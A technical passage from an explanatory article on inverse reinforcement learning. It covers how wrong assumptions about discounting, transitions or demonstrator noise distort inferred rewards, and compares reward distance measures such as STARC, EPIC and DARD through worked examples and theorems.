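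Let π be an optimal policy under R. Some other policy π' enters s more often or less often than π. If X has the right sign and is large enough, π' has a higher return than π, so π is no longer optimal. This works whatever the demonstrator's reward R is.

Suppose the demonstrator in the running example is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and a discount of 0.9, but the learner assumes a discount of 0.95. The true reward still fits the demonstrator's behaviour, because x, y and the end state all have an optimal value of 0 under either discount. Shaping the true reward with a discount of 0.95 and Φ(x) = −10 gives another reward function that fits.

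| | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a1 in s0 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 9.5 = −9.3 |
| Reward for either action in x | 0 | 10 |
| Value of a1 in s0 at discount 0.95 | 0.2 | −9.3 + 9.5 = 0.2 |
| Value of a1 in s0 at discount 0.9 | 0.2 | −9.3 + 9 = −0.3 |

The value of a2 is always 0. The inferred reward therefore makes a2 the best action in s0 at the demonstrator's own discount rate, although a1 is really the best.

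Any X below −4 would reverse the choice. If the learner assumed a γ of 0.901 instead of 0.95, X would have to be below −200, but the data don't rule out such rewards. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate assumed that a nearly correct γ would give nearly correct optimal policies, but they later showed that even a tiny error in γ can cause a very large error in the reward.

### A wrong transition function

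For the transition function τ, the proof needs only two equations. Suppose τ₁ and τ₂ give different probabilities for where action a leads from state s. A learner that assumes τ₁ can at best recover the expected reward of a under τ₁. We look for rewards on the possible next states that keep this expectation fixed while the expectation under τ₂ takes any value we choose. These equations always have a solution, because two different probability distributions both add up to 1 and so are never multiples of each other. We can therefore make action a better or worse than the other actions in s under τ₂ without affecting the fit.

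Suppose that a1 in s0 always leads to x, but the learner believes that it leads to y one time in five, as in the earlier example of S'-redistribution. A reward of 0.2 for reaching either state fits, but so does a reward of −1 for reaching x and 5 for reaching y. Since a1 never actually leads to y, the second reward function makes a1 worth −1 and a2 the best action.

The demonstrator can also be mistaken about the environment. Suppose the learner knows that a1 always leads to x, but the demonstrator believes that it leads to y one time in five. The demonstrator values reaching x at −1 and reaching y at 5, and so takes a1 about 55 per cent of the time, in the hope of reaching y. The learner infers a reward of 0.2 for reaching x and concludes that the demonstrator is better off with a1, although the demonstrator dislikes x.

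It does not matter which transition function τ is used to judge the rewards. If the learner's and the demonstrator's transition functions differ, τ must differ from at least one of them. If τ differs from the learner's, the learner's model is too ambiguous. If τ differs from the demonstrator's, the demonstrator's behaviour is too ambiguous for any model to tolerate. The same reasoning applies to discounts.

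### When the error does no harm

The theorem compares the true and inferred rewards under one shared τ and γ. A learner that assumes the wrong discount may also plan with it, and the two errors can then cancel. If a Boltzmann learner fits the data exactly, its Q* and the demonstrator's differ by the same amount for every action in a state, even though each uses its own discount, so both have the same best actions. In the table, planning with the inferred reward at 0.95 correctly selects a1, and the mistake appears only if someone later corrects the discount to 0.9. The error from a wrong τ cancels in the same way. Cancellation is not guaranteed for MCE learners, because their best policy has the smallest total surprisal, and that total depends on γ and τ.

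A learner can also avoid the problem by choosing a particular reward among those that fit, though Skalse and Abate do not discuss this. A Boltzmann learner that knows β can compute the advantages A* directly from the action probabilities and return them as the reward. Every state then has an optimal value of 0 under any discount and any transition function, so this reward always fits. It differs from the true reward only by shaping and S'-redistribution with the demonstrator's own γ and τ, so it orders policies correctly under that γ and τ. For an MCE learner, the reward α log π has the same properties.

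Rescuing the model with a preference among rewards does not count as tolerance, because tolerance requires every reward that fits the data to be right. The earlier argument that such a preference cannot rescue an ambiguous model does not apply here, because it concerned data from that model, and these data come from a demonstrator with a different discount γ or transition function τ. The rescue works only if the reward is used with the demonstrator's own γ and τ.

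Preferring small rewards is not enough. Suppose a1 in s0 gives no reward and a2 gives 0.05, with everything else as before. A Boltzmann learner that assumes a discount of 0.95 and picks the reward with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the behaviour will spread the loss at y over earlier and later transitions. At the true discount of 0.9, the reward it infers makes a1 about 0.04 better than a2, when a1 is actually 0.05 worse.

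### Moving a learned reward to a new environment

People often infer a reward instead of copying a policy because they hope to use the reward in new situations. The same argument shows that this is not guaranteed to work, even if the learner's model is exactly right, because reward functions that produce the same policy in the environment where the learner observes the demonstrator can have different optimal policies under another τ or γ.

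Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid with four actions, whose edges wrap around. In the slippery version, moving right leads with equal probability to the cell on the right or to one of the two cells diagonally above and below it, and the other actions slip similarly. In the dry version, every action works as intended. Two reward functions can look the same on the slippery grid and be opposites on the dry one, as with these values:

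| Move that actually happens | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |

On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both reward functions, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. The two demonstrators therefore behave identically there, but on the dry grid one wants to go right and the other left.

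Preferring one fitting reward over another cannot help here, since either could be the true one. Even if the transition functions differ for only one action in one state, the behaviour in the old environment does not constrain the expected reward of that action in the new one at all.

A new discount rate causes the same problem through reward shaping, unless actions never affect where the agent goes. A new starting distribution is harmless as long as the agent can still reach every state. One remedy is to watch the demonstrator in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues showed that this can reduce the ambiguity for MCE demonstrators, and the two demonstrators above could be told apart immediately on the dry grid.

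### Limiting what the demonstrator can want

These negative results depend on being able to shape or redistribute rewards, so they may not hold if the true reward belongs to a narrower class and the learner considers only that class. Skalse and Abate give the example of reward functions that are zero except on a single transition. No two of these differ by shaping, so the theorem on γ does not apply, and a model may tolerate a wrong discount rate.

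Their first paper states that the discount then does not affect which policies are optimal. This is true if every action has a certain outcome, since the agent just has to reach a good transition as soon as possible or put off a bad one as long as possible. It can fail when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the only reward is 1, for taking a particular action in a goal state. One route reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.92 and otherwise ends in failure, while another takes two steps but always succeeds. With a discount of γ, the first route is worth 0.92γ and the second γ². The safe route is therefore better when γ is 0.95, and the risky one when γ is 0.9.

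A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a discount of 0.9 will therefore take the risky route more often, and a learner that assumes 0.95 cannot explain this with any single-transition reward. The learner can at least detect the error from this conflict, and may even be able to infer the discount γ from the data. If the demonstrator can refuse the reward at the goal, and can also turn away one step earlier, where continuing is certain to reach the goal, the log-odds of continuing are γ times as large at the earlier choice.

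To handle a wrong τ, Skalse and Abate suggest considering only rewards that depend on the state and action, so that reward cannot be redistributed among next states, but they warn that a model may still fail to tolerate the error. With this restriction, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates a wrong τ under ORD only if, for every reward in the class, the demonstrator behaves as if τ were right and only β were different.

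The restriction does not help in the running example, because shaping can cause the same error. The learner again believes that a1 in s0 leads to y one time in five, when it always leads to x. Shaping the true reward with Φ(y) = −2 and averaging over next states under the learner's τ gives rewards of −0.16 for a1 in s0, −1.8 for a2, and 2 and −3 for the two actions in y. This reward depends only on states and actions, and it fits the data. In the real environment, it makes a1 worth −0.16 and a2 worth −1.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 0, so the learner again gets the best action wrong.

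## Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

ORD and OPT are yes-or-no criteria. In the running example, where one action in y loses 5, a learner fails under ORD whether it infers a loss of 4.9 or mistakes the loss for a gain. A distance between reward functions would distinguish these cases by measuring how large the error is.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* why the L2 distance, an obvious way to measure how far apart two reward functions are, is misleading. It is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two rewards for every transition. In the example, the L2 distance between the reward function R and 100R is about 495, although both rank all policies the same way. The distance between R/1000 and −R/1000 is only about 0.01, although they rank all policies in opposite orders.

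### Regret, soundness and completeness

A more useful distance would reflect how much someone could lose by relying on the wrong reward function. Suppose R₁ is the true reward and R₂ the learned one. An optimiser replaces a policy π₁ with another policy π₂ that is at least as good under R₂. The regret of this change is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), the return that it loses under the true reward. Rewards have no natural scale, so we divide by the gap between the best and worst possible returns. The worst-case regret is the largest value over all such changes:

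Reg(R₁, R₂) = max [ J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ] / [ max J₁ − min J₁ ], over all π₁ and π₂ with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁).

The distance between the true reward and the learned reward is 0 if optimising the learned reward never makes a policy worse under the true reward, and 1 if it could turn the best policy into the worst.

A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all reward functions,

Reg(R₁, R₂) ≤ U · d(R₁, R₂).

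It is complete if there is a constant L > 0 such that

Reg(R₁, R₂) ≥ L · d(R₁, R₂),

and if d is zero between any two reward functions under which all policies tie. Under a sound distance, a small value guarantees low regret. Under a complete one, a large value guarantees that some change of policy would be costly, so the distance raises no false alarms. U and L can depend on the environment but not on the reward functions.

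The distance must also be symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two reward functions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Mathematicians call such a distance a pseudometric if it can be zero between two different reward functions, as it should be for R and 100R.

### Building a STARC distance

A STARC (standardised reward comparison) distance measures how far apart two reward functions are after removing differences due to potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling. By the policy-order theorem, two reward functions rank policies the same way exactly when they differ only in these three ways.

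**Canonicalise.** A linear function c maps all reward functions that differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution to a single representative. One choice is value-adjusted levelling (VAL). It takes any fixed policy π and computes V^π(s), the expected return of π from state s under R. Then

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[ R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S') ].

Averaging over next states removes S'-redistribution. Shaping R with a potential Φ lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s), so the shaping terms cancel. The result is the advantage of taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start.

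Another choice is the representative with the smallest L2 norm, meaning the one closest to zero in L2 distance. The candidates form a flat space, so exactly one is closest. This version is convenient for proofs, but Skalse and colleagues found that it took too much computation to use in their experiments.

The table shows both versions for the running example. For VAL, π chooses evenly between the two actions.

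| Transition | Original | VAL | Smallest L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0, a1 → x | 0.2 | 1.225 | 0.87 |
| s0, a2 → y | 0 | −1.225 | −0.87 |
| x, either → end | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| y, a1 → end | 0 | 2.5 | 2.11 |
| y, a2 → end | −5 | −2.5 | −2.89 |
| end, either → end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing c(R) by its norm normalises it, which removes its scale. If c(R) is zero everywhere, which happens exactly when all policies are equally good under R, it stays unchanged.

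**Measure.** The last step takes the distance between the two standardised reward functions. Any norm will do for the last two steps, and the two norms can differ. Skalse and Abate use the smallest-norm representative and half the L2 distance as their standard version:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖₂, where s(R) = c(R) / ‖c(R)‖₂.

The factor of one half keeps d between 0 and 1. If θ is the angle between two nonzero standardised reward functions, then d = sin(θ/2).

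With VAL and half the L2 distance, in the example, inferring a loss of 4.9 instead of 5 gives a distance of about 0.0003 and a worst-case regret of about 0.0008. Inferring a loss of 0.1 gives a distance of 0.36 and a worst-case regret of 0.65. Both errors fail under ORD and pass under OPT, but the distance shows that only the second is serious.

### One state and three actions

The calculation is simplest in an environment with one state, where three actions give rewards such as (2, 1, 0) and always lead back to that state. With only one possible next state, S'-redistribution changes nothing. Shaping adds the same constant to all three rewards, so subtracting their average gives the smallest-norm representative. For (2, 1, 0) this is (1, 0, −1), and dividing by its norm gives (0.71, 0, −0.71).

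The table compares other reward functions with (2, 1, 0), which we take as the true reward.

| Learned reward | After subtracting the average | Angle | Distance | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 15, 10) | (5, 0, −5) | 0° | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 1) | (1, −1, 0) | 60° | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0, 1) | (0.33, −0.67, 0.33) | 90° | 0.71 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 2) | (−1, 0, 1) | 180° | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | none | 0.5 | 1 |

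The regret of 0.75 for (2, 0, 1) comes from two policies that tie under the learned reward. One mixes the first two actions evenly and the other always takes the third, so both earn 1 per step. Under the true reward, the first earns 1.5 per step and the second earns 0. The regret is this loss of 1.5 divided by 2, the difference between the best and worst policies.

In a large environment, two unrelated reward functions are usually nearly perpendicular after standardisation, so a typical pair is about 0.71 (half the square root of 2) apart. In an appendix to their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate instead write that roughly orthogonal reward functions have a distance of about 0.5, and that almost all pairs lie near this value. A distance of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, unless all policies are equally good under one of the two reward functions.

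### Why the guarantees hold

*Theorem.* Every STARC distance is sound and complete. The distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they have the same policy order. Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors.

To show soundness, suppose the two standardised reward functions differ by at most δ on every transition. The discount factors sum to 1/(1 − γ), so any policy's returns under the two functions differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). If π₂ is at least as good as π₁ under the second function, it can be worse under the first by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). Undoing the normalisation multiplies this loss by the norm of c(R₁). Skalse and colleagues show that the gap between the best and worst returns is a norm on canonicalised rewards. All norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors, so the loss is at most a constant times d times that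 gap.

The proof of completeness, like that of the policy-order theorem, treats J₁ and J₂ as linear functions of the discounted visit counts. The set of possible visit counts contains a small ball in a flat space, and each function increases fastest in one direction within that space. Skalse and colleagues prove that the angle between these two directions is at least a constant times d. They then pick two opposite points on the ball that have equal value under R₂ and differ as much as possible under R₁. This difference is proportional to the ball's diameter and to the sine of the angle, so the regret is at least a constant times d.

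Uniqueness follows quickly. If d₁ is complete with constant L₁ and d₂ is sound with constant U₂, then

L₁ · d₁ ≤ Reg ≤ U₂ · d₂.

So d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂, and by the same argument d₂ is at most U₁/L₂ times d₁. Skalse and colleagues conclude they have given "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between reward functions.

However, the constants can be very large or very small. Suppose the agent starts in state u with probability 0.999 and in state z otherwise. In each state, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and then the episode ends. A learner infers the correct rewards in u but swaps the rewards of the two actions in z. The L2 norm counts both states equally, so the standardised rewards are perpendicular and the distance is 0.71. The worst-case regret is only 0.002, because the agent rarely starts in z. In the one-state example, the same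 distance came with a worst-case regret of 1.

We can fix this by using the gap between the best and worst returns as the norm for both normalising and measuring. The distance in this example is then also 0.002. With this norm, the worst-case regret never exceeds the distance, so U = 1. This is because π₂ is at least as good as π₁ under the learned reward, so any loss must come from the difference between the two standardised return functions, and the distance is how much that difference varies across policies. However, computing this norm requires finding the best and worst policies, which researchers hope to avoid in large environments.

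### EPIC and DARD

The first distance of this kind was EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It removes shaping with the formula

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S') ],

where S, S' and A are states and actions drawn from fixed distributions, whatever the environment's transition function τ. EPIC then takes the Pearson distance √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two results. This equals half the L2 distance after normalising, with each transition weighted by its probability under the fixed distributions. The main difference from STARC is that EPIC does not remove S'-redistribution.

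EPIC does not require the transition function τ, which helps when the reward is meant for environments that nobody has specified yet. Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance bounds the regret of optimal policies. In their experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted the return of policies trained on the learned reward, even in unseen environments.

The disadvantage is that rewards for impossible transitions affect the distance. The earlier example set the reward for one impossible transition, R(s0, a1, y), to a million without affecting any policy's return. But if all other impossible transitions have reward 0 and all states and actions have equal weight, the EPIC distance between the original and the altered reward function is about 0.72, as if they were unrelated. Worse, adding the same million to that transition's reward in both R and −R makes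 the EPIC distance between them almost zero, although they rank policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues, who include EPIC's first author, Adam Gleave, prove in this way that EPIC is not sound. They also extend its regret bound from optimal policies to all pairs, but that bound scales with the L2 norm of R₁, not with the gap between R₁'s best and worst returns. With the million included, the norm is so large that the bound is useless for every policy. EPIC is not complete either. The earlier pair of reward functions, which assign 1 and 0.5 to the two outcomes of one action in opposite order, rank policies identically in every environment but have a positive EPIC distance.

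These flaws make EPIC unsuitable for studying which modelling errors IRL tolerates. S'-redistribution doesn't change the policies of any of the three standard models, so a learner can't rule it out from the data. Skalse and Abate show that S'-redistribution alone can produce two reward functions with an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1. A learner with exactly the right model could therefore appear almost completely wrong under EPIC.

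Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where the reward's values are unreliable. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states in the correction terms from τ, but it still removes only shaping.

Skalse and colleagues criticise DARD's correction. It depends jointly on s and s' in a way that potential shaping cannot, so the corrected reward may not order policies the same way as the original. Applying the correction twice can also give a different result from applying it once. Impossible transitions can affect the distance as well. In an environment where the agent cycles through three states whatever it does, all policies tie, yet two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions can have a positive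 DARD distance. DARD is therefore not complete in every environment.

Wulfe and colleagues gave no regret bound for DARD, and Skalse and colleagues leave open whether one exists. The example with the million shows that DARD is not sound as Wulfe and colleagues define it, with the correlation taken over all transitions. DARD's correction leaves the million in place, so R and −R again appear almost identical.

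| | Removes shaping | Removes S'-redistribution | Uses τ | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARC | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| EPIC | yes | no | no | no | no |
| DARD | yes | no | yes | no | no |

Although VAL uses τ, it needs only samples of what happens after each action, which are available wherever reinforcement learning is possible.

### How well the distances predict regret

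Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on randomly generated environments with 32 states, four actions and a discount of 0.95. In each environment they drew pairs of random reward functions, sometimes adding shaping, scaling or a constant. Random pairs are nearly always almost perpendicular, so they also moved from one reward function to the other in 16 steps to include similar pairs. This gave 49,152 comparisons. For each one, they computed the regret of optimising one reward function when the other was true, then swapped the roles and averaged the two results.

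The table shows how strongly some of the measures correlated with regret, using the L2 norm throughout.

| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Plain L2 distance | 0.304 |
| L2 distance after normalising only | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL | 0.856 |
| VAL without normalising | 0.146 |

Canonicalising and normalising both matter, since canonicalising alone is worse than doing neither. VAL did better than EPIC's correction in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. The choice of norm also mattered. VAL reached a correlation of 0.873 with the L1 norm, which adds up absolute values instead of squares, but with L2 it scored lower than DARD did with its best norms (0.861). EPIC reached 0.830. A variant of VAL scored highest, at 0.876, but it removes only shaping and gives unlikely transitions little weight, so it is not a true STARC distance. VAL was the most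 reliable, since its correlation never fell below 0.7 with any normalisation, while one version of EPIC dropped to 0.052.

The experiment somewhat favours STARC. The researchers drew a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, although only about five of the 32 next states were likely after any action. Most of the numbers in each reward function therefore had almost no effect on regret, but EPIC with equal weights counts them all. This would be less of a problem for a simple handwritten reward that depends only on the current state.

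A second experiment used Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states and actions. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate V^π for a random policy, then used sampling to estimate the distance from the true reward to four other reward functions. They did not halve the L2 distance, so values could range from 0 to 2.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
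| Same reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| Extra, less important target added | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The order is as expected, but the first value should be 0 and the last 2. Skalse and colleagues suggest that sampling noise inflates the estimates because the calculation makes all errors positive, and argue that this matters little for ranking reward functions. However, the regret guarantees require the actual distance, and an estimate of 0.90 could come from either a perfect reward or a seriously flawed one.

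### Use and criticism since 2023

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object to the amount of computation STARC needs. Comparing reward functions directly is meant to avoid training policies, but estimating V^π is also iterative and can take comparable effort. However, VAL can use any fixed policy, including a random one, so STARC doesn't require finding a good policy first. Nyanhongo and colleagues also describe STARC's advantage over EPIC and DARD in the random environments as marginal, while Skalse and colleagues call it noticeable.

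Nyanhongo and colleagues also criticise EPIC and DARD, because both need rewards for most possible transitions. On a 10 × 10 grid there are at least 10,000 combinations of start and end cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. The missing rewards distort the averages that EPIC and DARD use to remove shaping. Their distance, SRRD, adds more averages to compensate. They tested it in seven domains, including StarCraft II and medical records, and report that rewards from the same agent came out more similar, and rewards from different agents less similar, than under the earlier measures. This is useful for classifying agents, but it does not show that a small SRRD distance guarantees low regret.

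Researchers still use EPIC. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) applies it to rewards computed from images. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods that use language models to write and revise reward functions. It cites an EPIC analysis as evidence that later revisions mostly adjust coefficients.

All these distances need a true reward to compare with, so the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for cases where ground-truth rewards are available. Such rewards are available in simulations, but not when the learner is trying to discover what a person wants. Even in simulations, the reference reward may not capture what its designers wanted. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 policies scored above 75 per cent on the reference rewards for simulated humanoids,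 but the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. A learned reward at distance zero from such a reference would have the same fault.

This limitation matters less for the theory of misspecification, because researchers can prove theorems comparing the inferred reward with every possible true reward, without knowing which one is correct.

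### Is worst-case regret too strict?

Like ORD, worst-case regret covers pairs of policies that no optimiser would compare. In the one-state example, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) have the same best action, so a perfect optimiser loses nothing by confusing them. Yet the distance between them is 0.5, the same as between (2, 1, 0) and a constant reward, which gives no guidance. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is "fairly strong" and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

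The case for the strict definition, as for ORD, is that optimisers often stop before reaching the best policy. The strictness also did little harm in the random environments, where STARC predicted regret better than EPIC or DARD did, even though the researchers measured regret only for optimal policies.

There is also a mathematical obstacle to a weaker standard, which the STARC paper does not discuss. Suppose we wanted a distance that is sound and complete for the regret of optimal policies alone. Consider four reward functions for one state and three actions:

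(1, 0, 0), (1, 0.99, 0), (0.99, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0).

The first two have the same best action, as do the last two, so completeness requires a distance of zero within each pair. Mistaking one of the middle two for the other lowers the return by only 0.01, so their distance must be small. By the triangle inequality, the distance from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) must be just as small, and replacing 0.99 with numbers closer to 1 forces it to zero. But mistaking one of those two for the other lowers the return from the best possible to the worst, so a sound distance between them cannot be zero.

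Therefore, no distance can be both sound and complete for the regret of optimal policies. A sound distance must give some false alarms, as STARC does for (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Someone who knows the true reward and will always optimise fully can avoid these false alarms by training a policy on the learned reward and measuring its regret under the true reward.

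## Extending the classification to other models and to real data

Under ORD, the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models both tolerate a wrong noise setting and nothing else. Skalse and Abate argue that most models whose policy changes smoothly with the reward should have the same kind of tolerance.

### Why models absorb errors of scale

A behavioural model is continuous if small enough changes in the rewards cause only small changes in the policy. The Boltzmann-rational and MCE models are continuous, but the optimality model is not, because a tiny change in reward can switch the best action.

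*Theorem.* If a continuous model gives R and cR the same policy for every reward function R and every positive number c, then it gives all reward functions the same policy.

To prove this, let c shrink towards zero. Then cR approaches zero everywhere, so by continuity the policy for cR approaches the policy for zero reward. But the policy for cR is the same for every c, so it must equal the policy for zero reward, whatever R is.

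A model that gives every reward function the same policy provides no information about the reward, so the output of a useful continuous model must depend on the scale of at least some reward functions. Rescaling a reward function does not change its policy order. If the model is also unambiguous up to ORD, the factorisation lemma therefore implies that it tolerates the different model obtained by rescaling the reward first. In the two standard models, this rescaling is equivalent to changing β or α.

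Skalse and Abate also prove that a continuous model whose ambiguity is exactly ORD cannot produce every policy that gives all actions a positive probability. The theorem above implies the stronger result that no continuous model has exactly this ambiguity. Such a model would ignore scale, so it would give every reward function the same policy, and its ambiguity could not be ORD. Skalse and Abate's result is more informative about models that are continuous except where all policies tie. One example is the stakes-adjusted model, which divides all rewards by the largest gap. Any model of this kind that ignores scale must keep its action probabilities above some minimum, as the stakes-adjusted model does.

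The theorem guarantees sensitivity to scale for some rewards, but not necessarily for all. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a model could react to scale only when rewards are close to zero, though they consider this unnatural. Tolerance of scale errors also doesn't imply tolerance of the errors people are likely to make.

Suppose a learner assumes that the demonstrator misjudges each Q* by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution and that the demonstrator then takes the action that seems best. Doubling the spread of these misjudgements has the same effect as halving every reward, so the learner tolerates a wrong spread under ORD. It does not tolerate a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. If it watches one with β = 1 in the running example, it infers that the gap in y is about 20 times the gap in s0, when it is actually 25 times. It still gets the best actions right, but it gets the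 policy order wrong.

The factorisation lemma also makes some well-known human biases quick to check. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) represents loss aversion by a demonstrator who feels a gain of r as log(1 + r) and a loss of r as −c log(1 + r), where c sets how much losses weigh. This demonstrator plans correctly but with distorted rewards, so if it also chooses by the Boltzmann rule, its model is f(t(R)), where f is the Boltzmann-rational model and t is the distortion. The Boltzmann-rational model then tolerates the bias under OPT only if t preserves the best actions, which it does not. With a discount of 0.9, a single reward of 10 now is better than a reward of 3 now and another 3 one step later, which are worth 5.7 together. After the distortion, the single reward is worth 2.40 and the pair 2.63. A Boltzmann learner therefore gets the best action wrong, so its model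 does not tolerate this bias even under OPT.

### A learner that assumes ε-greedy behaviour

An ε-greedy demonstrator chooses uniformly at random among the best actions with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise among all actions. If the learner assumes ε = 0.1 and there are two actions, its model allows only three policies in each state. The demonstrator takes a1 with probability 0.95 if a1 is best, 0.5 if the actions tie and 0.05 if a2 is best. Because the policy jumps between these values, the model is not continuous, and it can be unaffected by the scale of the reward without being useless.

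Two reward functions give the same policy under this model exactly when they have the same best actions. The model's ambiguity is therefore OPT, and applying any optimality-preserving transformation before the model leaves it unchanged. By the factorisation lemma, the model tolerates no error under OPT. It also tolerates none under ORD, since it is too ambiguous in all but the smallest environments.

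This verdict also applies to demonstrators with ε = 0.2, who take the best action 90 per cent of the time. The learner's model does not allow a probability of 0.9, so the data are impossible under it. But a learner that picks the most probable of its three explanations would still choose correctly, because it prefers "a1 is best" to "the actions tie" whenever the frequency of a1 exceeds log 10 / log 19, or about 0.78.

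| Demonstrator | Frequency of best action | What the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 0.95 | correct best action |
| ε = 0.2 | 0.90 | correct best action |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.75 | a tie |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1, in y | 0.993 | correct best action |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1, in s0 | 0.55 | a tie |

With enough data, this learner identifies the best actions of every ε-greedy demonstrator with ε below about 0.43. In the opposite case, where a Boltzmann learner watches an ε-greedy demonstrator, the learner does meet the definition of tolerance under OPT, because the demonstrator takes the best actions most often.

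The definition therefore gives the same score of zero to two different learners. One assumes full optimality and records only which actions occur, so it infers a tie as soon as the demonstrator slips once, while the other assumes ε = 0.1 and can cope with many slips. The definition does not distinguish them because it covers only errors that cannot be detected from the data, and all such errors are harmful for both models.

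One way to repair this is to count only the most frequent actions in each state as data, which is possible because the functions f and g can return anything. The models with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 then become the same function, so the learner has made no error. A learner's classification therefore depends on which features of the behaviour it uses as well as on the formula it assumes.

### Unlimited data, fixed policies and unknown priors

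The theory assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. Skalse and Abate expect that a large finite sample would give similar results, and leave a rigorous analysis to later work. This is reasonable for any one reward function, but no sample size is large enough for all reward functions. In the running example, the learner needs about 400 visits to s0 before the expected frequency of a1 lies two standard errors above one half. If every reward were a hundredth as large, the learner would need about four million visits.

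Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, under any continuous model, two reward functions can have arbitrarily similar policies but a STARC distance of 1, the largest possible. Their example is a tiny reward and its negative, which both produce nearly the same policy as zero reward. They consider such rewards unlikely in practice, but show that requiring every reward function to have a certain L2 norm does not remove the problem. Adding the same large shaping term to both rewards gives them the required norm without changing either one's ordering of policies.

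Fixing the norm after removing shaping and S'-redistribution does help. The remaining reward functions form a closed and bounded set. On this set, the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models are continuous and give different reward functions different policies, so policies that are close enough must come from close reward functions.

The classification also makes the idealising assumption that each reward function leads to exactly one policy. Skalse and Abate suggest a fixed rule for breaking ties, and also consider letting a model return a set of policies. Most of their results would still hold, but the learner would have to observe the whole set. In reality it usually sees only one of the policies, unless it has data from several people.

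The theory also ignores any prior knowledge of which rewards are likely. Under ORD and OPT, a learner's preference among rewards that fit does not affect which errors its model tolerates, but it can have some effect when error is measured by a distance. If the two most distant members of a group of indistinguishable reward functions are 0.4 apart, a learner that always picks a central member may never be wrong by more than 0.2. No choice can guarantee a smaller error, because by the triangle inequality any choice is at least 0.2 from one of the two most distant members.

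Knowing something about the true reward does not help much by itself either. When the learner's reward must work under a different γ or τ, for instance, every group of indistinguishable reward functions contains pairs at a STARC distance of 1 or arbitrarily close to it. By the triangle inequality, every true reward function therefore has an indistinguishable partner at a distance of about 0.5 or more. Ruling out such cases requires restricting the rewards the learner may infer as well as the possible true rewards.

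### Limiting the possible rewards

Let C be a set of reward functions that contains the true reward and every reward that the learner may return. All four conditions of tolerance then apply only to rewards in C. For example, C might contain only weighted sums of known features, a common assumption in practice.

*Theorem.* If f tolerates g on the full set of reward functions, it also tolerates g on C, unless f and g are identical on C. Conversely, if f tolerates g on C and is unambiguous on the full set, then on the full set f tolerates some model that is identical to g on C.

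For the converse, define a new model that equals g on C and f everywhere else. The only new case is a true reward R₂ in C that the learner explains with some R₁ outside C. Because f tolerates g on C, some R₃ in C also explains the data and is equivalent to R₂. Since f is unambiguous and gives R₁ and R₃ the same policy, R₁ is equivalent to R₃ and hence to R₂.

The first half of the theorem also requires that, for every true reward in C, C contains a reward that explains the data. The published proof omits this condition. Suppose C contains only one reward function, the learner assumes β = 1 and the demonstrator has β = 0.1. If all reward functions were allowed, the learner would explain the data by dividing every reward by ten, but the rescaled reward function is not in C.

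This gap matters in practice because many methods fix the scale of the reward in advance. Suppose the learner in the running example already knows that the loss in y is 5 and only has to infer the reward for a1. If the demonstrator's β is 0.1 instead of 1, the learner infers a reward of 0.02 instead of 0.2. If it had not known the loss, it would have inferred a loss of 0.5, and the policy order would have been right. Fixing the scale therefore protects the learner against small errors in the policy but removes its tolerance of a wrong noise setting.

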